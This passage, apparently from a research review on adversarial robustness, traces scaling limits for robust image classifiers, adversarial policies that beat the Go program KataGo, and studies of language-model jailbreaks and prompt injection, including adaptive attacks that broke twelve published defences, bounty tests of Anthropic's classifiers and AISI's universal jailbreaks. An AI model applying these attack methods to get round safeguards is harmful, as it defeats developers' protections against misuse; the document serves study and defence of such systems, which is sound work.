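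Bartoldson and his co-authors also found that robust accuracy, as a fraction, is close to $1.26-0.75L$. With unlimited perfect pictures and an infinitely large network, $L$ would be 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%. Their best generator produced imperfect pictures, which would raise this minimum $L$ to about 0.56 and lower the ceiling to about 84%.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large and had been trained on too few pictures. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, beat it by about a point. To set the new record of 73.71%, the researchers trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million pictures (300 million different ones, some used twice). This took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, gaining three more points with the same generator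 would take about twenty times as many.

Researchers estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set the record, and would occupy 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors of the time for about 3,000 years. They concluded that further progress needs better training methods and network designs.

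The formula deserves some trust near the range where it was tested, because it predicted the results of training runs that were not used to fit it. The estimate of $10^{30}$ extends it by a factor of nearly a billion, and the ceiling extends it to infinity. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. All the figures assume the same kind of network and training method, so they show what it would take to continue with the approach that had worked since 2019. A better method would have a different formula.

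### Pictures that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and his co-authors suspected that the test was partly responsible for the ceiling, so they compared the ceiling with human performance. Their record network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three team members labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images and then the originals, and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions.

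The three people were correct on about 64% of the altered pictures, 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 was correct on 44%. If the people would also have recognised the 7,371 pictures the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the ceiling in the first formula.

The researchers called an altered picture invalid unless at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7% of the test set. The often-quoted "about a tenth" is the share that the average person got wrong. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse, for example, looks like a dog. In pictures only 32 pixels wide, a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what people see.

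Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The invalid pictures make 100% an unrealistic target, but they do not explain why networks do worse than people.

Three raters from the team that proposed the idea are a weak basis for a human standard. The researchers acknowledge this and have put some of the pictures in an online quiz so that others can add to the estimate. The close match between the human score and the ceiling could also be a coincidence, because the formula contains no information about people. The evidence that some pictures are invalid is stronger, since earlier experiments by other researchers also found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, the share of invalid pictures should grow as defences improve,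 and part of the benchmark will become impossible to pass.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of a defence, because adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 defended networks from the leaderboard, comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifier and that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

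| Pictures and budget | Defended networks | Their mean clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier | Mean gap to the best, in points | Mean gap to a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 on every value | 98 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 99.5% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 on every value | 38 | 66.6% | 96.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 on every value | 30 | 73.1% | 91.0% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

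These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, less than six points below the best ordinary classifier. Mądry and his co-authors' 2017 network lost eight points of clean accuracy. The 2024 record network has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, about a point below the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, though it was trained on 300 million extra pictures.

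By that comparison, the loss of accuracy from robust training has nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10. But ordinary classifiers also improved, and the best of them misclassifies 0.5% of unattacked images, while the record robust network misclassifies 6.3%, more than twelve times as many. On CIFAR-100, even the ten most robust networks are 21 points behind.

The comparison with similar designs is rough, because Bunzel had to use a related design with a published score for about half of the networks. His list of ordinary classifiers also has gaps. It gives 93.57% as the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018, although Mądry and his co-authors had measured 95.2% a year earlier. He also names MeanSparse as the most robust network, at 75.28%, but the leaderboard was already showing the lower figure about three months earlier.

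### A barrier or an exit

Bunzel found no network from after 2024 on the leaderboard. The record may have stopped rising because researchers could not raise it further or because they stopped trying.

If researchers had hit a barrier, there should be many new networks that fall short of the record. 2022 fits that pattern, with 17 new networks and no new record. The benchmark gained no new networks in 2025 or early 2026, so it has no failed attempts from that period to learn from. Nobody seems to have published a higher CIFAR-10 score elsewhere in 2025 or 2026, although such a paper could easily go unnoticed. Researchers also have little reason to submit a network that falls short of the record, so some attempts may be missing from the benchmark.

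Work on CIFAR-10 continued. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to ResNet-18, a small and fairly old network design. It reports a gain of five points over the same network with plain adversarial training, under a mixture of standard attacks. Such work is meant to improve on comparable small networks, so the overall record hardly matters. *Auto-ART* (April 2026), a paper about tools for testing robustness, still described a 2023 network with 70.69% as the state of the art, although the actual record was three points higher.

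Researchers probably left the benchmark partly because setting a new record had become expensive. The current record came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that runs some of the world's largest supercomputers. Few university groups could pay for twenty times as much computing to gain three points on a set of tiny photographs, and the companies that could afford it had other uses for their machines. The record also barely moved in 2021 and 2022, when many people were still trying to beat it, and this is better evidence than their later departure that the problem itself is difficult.

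### The pace before and after automatic testing

The record rose more slowly after AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, though it should have risen faster if a trusted test speeds up a field. Between June 2017, when Mądry and his co-authors put their paper online, and December 2019, when the conference that published the 59.53% network took place, the record rose by about six points a year and robust error fell by 12% a year. From then until the current record in July 2024, it rose by about three points a year and error fell by 9% a year. If the second period runs to April 2026, the figures are about two points and 7%.

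Progress should slow somewhat if scores cannot go much above 90%. The gap between scores and the human estimate of 90.5% shrank by 15% a year before December 2019 and by about 13% a year from then until July 2024. The slowdown is milder by this measure, but there is still no sign of faster progress. The comparison is a weak test of AutoAttack's benefits because other things changed too, including the first use of large amounts of extra data in 2019, and nobody can say how the field would have developed without a common test.

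All of these early scores were measured after the papers came out, and the scores originally claimed give a very different history. A defence posted in September 2019 claimed 68.7%, nine points above the true record of that year, but AutoAttack later measured it at 36.5%. No defence truly reached 68.7% until 2023. By the published claims, the field advanced by more than 20 points between 2018 and 2019 and then by fewer than seven in the next five years, even counting the 75.28% claimed for MeanSparse.

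AutoAttack therefore changed what researchers believed more clearly than it changed how fast they advanced. It showed at once that many approaches did not work, and it gave later researchers a reliable list of those that did. Croce and colleagues found that the best networks on that list were all variants of the adversarial training introduced in 2017, with more data and some refinements to the training. The network that set the 2024 record is also a variant of that method.

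## From image classifiers to Go programs and language models, 2022 to 2026

Image classifiers might be fragile only because they are not yet good enough, in which case more capable systems would be more robust. Go programs can be used to test this idea because they play far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The winner can be checked exactly under the rules.

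### A player that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position, but it had no access to the weights and so could not use its gradients. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

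The first adversary that Wang and his co-authors trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead at possible moves). Its training took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day), about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. They then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

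Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced a more serious result. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions the program examines before it plays), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before the capture.

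Training this adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, although KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the trick without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and his co-authors know, none of them had found the weakness.

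### Three defences

The weakness was hard to repair, even though people can learn to avoid the trap in a few minutes. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the trap in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

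Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's defence and two of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a network working from small neighbourhoods might misjudge large groups. They trained fresh adversaries against each defence. (One of the figures below, the 27%, is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers were employed.)

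| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring trap | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick, not using rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring trap | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
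| After the nine-round arms race | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer version | Ring trap | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program. But the adversaries still took less computing to train than the programs they beat. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% as much, and the last adversary of the arms race took 26%. The May 2024 version of KataGo was trained on positions from two earlier adversaries, and a newly trained one still beat it more than half the time.

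Each round of the arms race produced a program that, with a little search, beat the previous adversary in over 95% of games. The next adversary then varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find every version equally easy to defend against, but the network had to learn each one separately. Networks trained against the one-step image attack of 2014 failed similarly against PGD.

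Tseng and his co-authors think a much larger collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle was the computing needed to find them, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender to resist them.

### Strength and robustness in one program

In Go, researchers can compare progress on ability with progress on robustness in the same program, and the same rules decide every game. Comparisons between fields usually involve different systems and measurements.

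Go programs gained strength quickly. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top thirty professionals. KataGo overtook it in 2019 after only 513 GPU-days of training. By 2022 KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days and was stronger still. Its network could compete with top professionals without looking ahead. Robustness improved more slowly. About a year and a half of adversarial training moved KataGo from losing nearly always to losing about half the time, at a much higher search setting. No Go program that withstands freshly trained adversaries seems to have appeared since.

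Go should have been an easy case. An attacker has only a few hundred legal moves each turn, and playing well should not conflict with playing robustly, because every opponent is already trying to win. KataGo was also far stronger than it needed to be to recognize the trap.

The match is imperfect for two reasons. First, Wu mainly wanted a strong program and gave the trap at most a few tenths of a percent of the practice games, so robustness received a small share of the effort. Second, a few hundred games against known opponents are enough to measure strength, but a claim of robustness covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has trained yet, so games can refute it but not establish it. Three years of ordinary play had not revealed a weakness that an expert could learn to exploit by hand.

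### What changed with language models

With language models, researchers no longer have even an exact test of whether a single attack succeeded. They study two main problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

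In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. They first circulated the paper in 2025 under another title and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning the next year. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences described earlier.

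An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier mislabels an image, for example by labeling a horse as a frog. To judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Rando and his co-authors point out that even people struggle with this, because someone without expertise cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

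Attacks on language models also have no agreed limit. Researchers limited changes to images because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the label trivially. A developer wants a language model never to give out certain information, whatever anyone types, so there is no original input to stay close to and no equivalent of 8/255. Some attackers also retrain the model or remove parts of it. Without a common limit, reported success rates may measure different things, and nobody can certify a model's robustness because the set of inputs a certificate would cover has not been specified.

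Automatic search for text attacks is weak too, even though there are fewer possibilities to search. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ different texts of 20 pieces, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of the small horse photograph. Text is harder to search because a word can't be changed by a small amount, whereas an attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly by following the gradient. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used automatic attack that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each. That is 256,000 queries for one short text, compared with 20 gradient computations for a standard attack on a picture. Skilled people still find better attacks than programs do.

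To score thousands of answers, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether each one is harmful. These judges sometimes disagree with people, and many count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. They are also open to attack, and they can make a defence look stronger than it is. If a developer filters answers with a model that resembles the judge, the filter blocks the answers the judge would have marked as harmful, and the score leaves out any harmful answers that both models miss.

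Researchers also may not know which version of a model they are testing, because companies run many of the most important models on their own servers and change them without notice. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later and fails cannot tell whether the original report was wrong or the company has patched the system.

Rando and his co-authors consider several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not give the right label. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that nobody can check that it never appears. Another is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best ones. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they also say that nobody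 can measure robustness against the best attacks well enough to track it.

### Whether researchers pursued the wrong goals

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, agree with much of this but put more of the blame on researchers. They argue that robustness research on images stagnated largely because people tried to improve their benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous testing. Existing attacks broke the improvised defences that resulted, leaving later researchers little to build on. They expect work on language models to stagnate too unless researchers choose better objectives.

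Schwinn and his co-authors cite benchmarks that count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a failure of robustness as an example of a bad objective. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy text even when nobody is attacking them. A single overall score then doesn't distinguish a model that breaks its rules under attack from one whose developer chose different rules. The researchers recommend measuring one kind of harm at a time, working on models whose weights are public, and setting up shared leaderboards.

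They also found that a routine check on evaluations of image defences does not work for language models. In the check, evaluators remove the limit on how much an attack can change the image and confirm that every attack then succeeds. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text, so a failed attack is not evidence that the test is faulty.

Their diagnosis explains the broken defences of 2017 to 2020 well, but it fits later events less well. From 2020, research on image classifiers had most of what they recommend, including one narrow objective, public weights, a standard attack and a leaderboard. Fewer false claims survived, yet the record on CIFAR-10 rose more slowly than before. Better objectives would probably save language model researchers a good deal of wasted work, but the experience with image classifiers gives little reason to expect fast progress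 as well.

### Paid attackers and government testers

The best evidence of practical progress comes from companies that put several layers of protection around a model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe one such system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Besides training the model to refuse, they added two more models, one to screen what users type and one to check the answer as it appears and stop it if it becomes harmful. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

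The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (the 90% range is 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the figure is usually given as "over 3,000 hours"). None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and none got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's. One report looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, not in the screening models.

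This was a much harder test than most image defences had faced before publication, because the attackers had not invented the system and had money at stake. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. Sharma and his co-authors then built a system that needed less computing. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Those blocking rates come from an automatic test with a prepared set of attacks, whereas the system that the paid attackers failed to break was the impractical prototype.

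The scoring also depends on choices that researchers can change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up, again uses a language model to grade the answers, and counts an answer as successful if it earns half the score of an unprotected model's answer. But it uses eight questions, while the first test used ten. "Universal" therefore means something slightly different in each test, and the two counts of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable.

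Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, across several companies, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system, while attacking another released six months later took an expert over seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

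A fortyfold increase in six months would be extraordinary progress by the standards of image classifiers, but two systems are too few to show a trend. AISI also reports that some very recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Hours of expert work also measure something different from robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on how long an attack took to find. Both systems failed by the standard of robust accuracy, and once somebody has spent seven hours finding an attack, the next person may need only minutes to use it. The delay is still valuable to a company that can detect attackers and repair weaknesses.

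### Twelve more defences

Nasr and his co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions added to the model's input | 3 | 95% or more for all three |
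| Training the model on attacks prepared in advance | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden test to detect tampering | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The old and new figures differed mostly because the attackers tried harder. Two of the instruction-based defences let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed, published set, but over 95% once Nasr and his co-authors adapted their attacks to each defence. For one of the trained models, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. As in the 2020 study of thirteen image defences, known ideas were enough to break the defences when the attackers applied them carefully. The researchers also checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely fooled the automatic scoring.

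The researchers consider the testing of these language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. Many developers had run only old attacks from a fixed list or an unmodified general-purpose automatic attack. In an online competition the researchers held, over 500 participants together succeeded on every case in a selected set, while a careful automatic search succeeded on 69%. AutoAttack gave the image field an easy-to-run minimum test, but language models have nothing comparable if such a search misses nearly a third of the weaknesses that people find.

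The twelve defences cannot be ranked by these percentages, because the tests differed between defences. Nasr and his co-authors did not choose the defences at random, so their results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. Carlini and Tramèr also took part in this study, so the case that the field has stagnated depends on the work of a small group of people, as it did for image classifiers.

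These results are consistent with the evidence from Anthropic and AISI. Nasr and his co-authors tested the twelve defenses one at a time, and most were single measures, whereas the companies combine several layers and repair them as attacks come in. But Nasr and his co-authors also report that stacking several filters did not stop their attacks, so layering alone does not explain the companies' better results. Anthropic's attackers also had to succeed on ten questions with one strategy, which is harder than succeeding once.

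### More money and a weaker check

Companies that sell language models have commercial reasons to pay for safeguards, while makers of CIFAR-10 image classifiers never did. If a lack of money had been the main obstacle to robustness, robustness should have improved once these companies started paying. If good checks are essential to progress, robustness should have stalled, because checking had become harder.

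AISI's tests give the first prediction limited support. Its researchers conclude that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and resources its developer put into them. They found almost no connection between robustness and general ability, with differences in scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2 = 0.097$). The same model could also be much better defended against requests about biological weapons, where companies had concentrated their work, than against other harmful requests. Part of that difference may arise because few people have innocent reasons to ask about some biological topics, so a developer can block them without annoying many customers.

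The published defences fit the second prediction better. Researchers reported near-perfect results for them, but the defences failed under determined attack. Much the same had happened with image defences before 2020, when researchers had more ways to notice the error. Even without a formal definition of harm, a company that keeps paying people to attack its own system can learn from every successful attack, and it learns much more than a university group that tests its defence once against a list of old attacks.

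So spending seems to have made some attacks take considerably more work without making any tested system secure. It is unclear how fast this is happening. AISI identifies the system that withstood seven hours of attack only as "Model B", so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. On RobustBench, researchers can run a new attack against a network from 2018 as easily as against one from 2024. To allow the same for language models, companies would have to keep old versions, with their safeguards, open to testing.

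## The people, money and computing the field received

Slow progress on robust image classifiers counts against the claim that alignment research lags because it lacks resources, but only if the robustness field had enough people, money and computing. The usual evidence that it did is the number of papers.

### Many papers, fewer defences

Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples for years. The summary of his talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) put the total at over 1,000, with more than one new paper a day. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, he gave a figure of more than 9,000 over ten years. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at the university now continues it with a program trained on his choices, which had added 2,806 papers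 by 1 September 2026. These figures work out to nearly six papers a day between 2019 and 2025 and eight a day since, though the selection methods differ.

Researchers had therefore moved to other parts of adversarial machine learning, rather than leaving it, when the CIFAR-10 leaderboard stopped growing. Waseda University lists 226 papers for August 2026, with titles about malware detectors, Tor traffic, poisoned document collections for language models, and robots that obey instructions on a piece of paper. Only a small minority are about training an image classifier to resist small changes. The program keeps any paper that it scores at 40% or more, so a few are unrelated to the subject, such as one comparing quantum methods for detecting attacks on power grids.

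*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI agents, provides the best guide to how researchers divided their effort. To collect defences for the test, the team searched about 612,000 papers posted online over ten years. A simple filter left just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o identified 1,652 of these as possibly about defences. Defence papers therefore made up about one in six, or perhaps fewer, because the team deliberately kept doubtful papers. The rest include papers on attacks, theory and measurement, as well as papers the first filter kept by mistake, in unknown proportions.

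These counts allow a crude estimate of the number of people. Carlini has used six months as the time somebody might spend on one defence. At that rate, 165 defence papers a year would take about 80 people working full time. Most papers have several authors, so the true figure could be a few times higher. Applying the same rate to Carlini's whole list gives about 1,000 people for 2019 to 2025.

Adversarial machine learning as a whole was therefore probably larger than technical AI safety research, for which McAleese counted about 600 people in 2025. The part that tried to build robust models may have been no larger than AI safety research. Both fields were tiny compared with the 100,000 machine-learning researchers in Aschenbrenner's comparison. Adversarial robustness does have thousands of papers, as is often said, but that description makes the effort on defences sound several times bigger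 than it was.

Testing other people's defences received even less effort. Carlini and colleagues count a little over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652 papers. They explain that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers wait until they have several that illustrate a new kind of failure. This is why the 2017 study covered ten defences and the 2020 study covered thirteen.

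Old defences are also hard to run. The team narrowed the 1,652 papers to 211 that clearly proposed a defence, had public code and differed enough from one another. They got only 46 to work. Most of the rest failed after a few hours of effort because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The team does not suggest that those papers were wrong. Rerunning an attack takes little computing, but somebody has to maintain the code, and hardly anyone had a reason to.

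### The Pentagon's programme

The best-documented public money came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In describing a planned programme, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defences seemed much harder to develop than attacks (quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019). The agency announced the programme in February 2019 as Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD (DARPA, 2019). The programme's standard example was a self-driving car that reads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

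DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for GARD in the 2019 fiscal year and requested $17.2 million for 2020. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The figures for 2019, 2020 and 2024 total about $33 million. If GARD cost between $10 million and $17 million in each year from 2021 to 2023, the whole programme cost roughly $63 million to $85 million. This range is uncertain because the figures for those middle years are interpolated and the amounts requested for other years may differ from what was spent.

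The awards went to companies as well as universities. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology under a four-year contract that it described only as "multimillion-dollar". A group at the University of Maryland received $3.1 million, partly to develop defences with mathematical guarantees, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. If each researcher cost $200,000 a year, the whole programme would have paid for 50 to 70 people over its six fiscal years. That is a large number compared with the estimated 80 people working full time on defences, though GARD covered much more than small changes to photographs.

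DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's outputs: a testbed for comparing defences, a software toolbox, a set of images for testing printed patches that confuse object detectors, and a collection of deliberately simple defences for practising attacks. Researchers from Google, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies produced them. Most are tools for testing. In budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, DARPA blamed the brittleness of existing defences partly on "weak methods for testing and evaluation", so it was deliberately paying for better methods.

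Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. He was describing his own agency's programme, and the claim is hard to assess because he did not name a defence or give a score.

GARD was a modest programme by DARPA's standards. For 2020, DARPA (2019) requested $26.1 million for research on AI systems that explain their decisions and $25.6 million for proving that autonomous machines are safe, each about 50% more than GARD's $17.2 million. C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies* puts the agency's 2023 request for all AI work at $412 million. DARPA told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through one campaign, AI Next. GARD's estimated cost is 3 or 4% of that.

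Much of the remaining money is hard to trace. Google employed both Goodfellow and Carlini for years, and the 2024 record came from a US government laboratory. Universities such as ETH Zurich, where three of the five people who wrote *AutoAdvExBench* worked, paid researchers from general funds and grants. A total for the field would have to include the salaries companies paid for this work, but companies do not normally publish what they spend on a single research topic.

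### Computing

The gap between robustness and capabilities research is widest in computing. The CIFAR-10 record network of 2024 took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published the same year, reports that the company's largest language model took $3.8\times10^{25}$, about ten thousand times as many.

Bartoldson and his co-authors calculated that $10^{30}$ operations would keep 25,000 of the best graphics processors busy for about 3,000 years. At that speed, a single processor does $10^{21}$ operations in about four weeks:

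$$\frac{25{,}000\times 3{,}000\ \text{years}}{10^{9}}=0.075\ \text{years}\approx 27\ \text{days}$$

They also estimate that the $10^{30}$ operations would be hundreds of millions of times what their record used, so the record took at most about $5\times10^{21}$ operations, or five months on one processor. The Go program KataGo had used over 15,000 GPU-days by 2022, at least a hundred times as long, though on older and slower processors.

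Besides the record run, the team used computing for earlier experiments and for generating training images. Still, a big company could easily have taken the next step. The run twenty times as large, which was predicted to gain three more points, would take less than three hours on 25,000 processors. Nobody seems to have published such a run, although other companies and laboratories had the machines for it.

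Some companies could easily have afforded the work on CIFAR-10 after 2024, but they had little reason to want the result.

### Who would buy a robust classifier

A company that replaces its ordinary image classifier with a robust one gives up accuracy on every unaltered picture in return for protection against attacks. On CIFAR-10 the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of unaltered pictures wrong, and the record robust one gets 6.3% wrong. Under attack the robust network gets 26.3% wrong. Assume that the ordinary one gets everything wrong under attack, and let $a$ be the share of incoming pictures that somebody has attacked. The two make equally many mistakes when

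$$0.005(1-a)+a=0.063(1-a)+0.263a$$

which gives $a\approx0.07$. If fewer than about 7% of the pictures are attacks, the company makes fewer mistakes with the ordinary classifier.

Few businesses are attacked nearly that often, and a phone that sorts its owner's holiday photographs has no attackers. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, though, and where one successful attack could kill somebody, a much lower attack rate would justify the robust network. But in DARPA's stop sign example, a person who wants to cause a crash can also remove the sign, and a robust classifier doesn't protect against that.

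Some companies do face many attackers. UMIACS mentions systems that detect copyrighted or terrorist material, and people who upload such material have every reason to alter it. But they have no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of the original. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can crop it, mirror it or change its colours, and viewers will tolerate that. A network that tops the leaderboard is protected against small pixel changes, but the filter's owner has more need of protection against these other edits.

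The most obvious customer for this research was an army, because armies expect skilled enemies and care about rare failures. Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Robust image classification relied mostly on grants, while capabilities research had paying customers for each improvement.

Language models gave their developers a stronger incentive to fund defenses, as the developers' spending on safeguards shows. That money came too late to help image classifiers, and much of it pays for filters and testing that would be no use on the image benchmark CIFAR-10.

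### Agents that break defences

Since 2025 the field has had a new source of labour in AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a paper describing a defence, along with the code, and the agent must write a program that produces images to defeat it. The score is the defended classifier's accuracy on those images, so no person has to judge the result and a partly successful attack earns partial credit. Carlini and colleagues chose the task because human specialists publish the same work. Unlike on most benchmarks, an agent that did well would be producing research.

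The first version, from March 2025, had 75 implementations of defences. Of these, 51 came from the 46 papers whose code still ran, because some papers describe several defences or have more than one implementation. The other 24 were the practice defences from the GARD programme, which use ideas from published papers but have short, tidy code.

The same team (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. By then, newer models had scored higher on it.

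| Agent | Practice defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, March and July 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real defences, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents combined, July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The two columns measure different skills. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, both made by Anthropic, did almost equally well on the practice defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. In March, the agent that did best on the real defences was well behind on the practice ones. Both sets use ideas from the same literature, so much of the difficulty of the real defences must come from their code, which researchers wrote for their own use and seldom documented. Athalye and his co-authors found in 2018 that human attackers had the same trouble.

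An agent might also succeed by remembering a published attack. The team tested for this in March by giving agents the paper that had already broken a defence, and the success rate hardly improved. This suggests that memory contributed little to the scores, but also that those agents could not follow a published attack even when they had it. Better agents could, so contamination is likely to affect later scores more.

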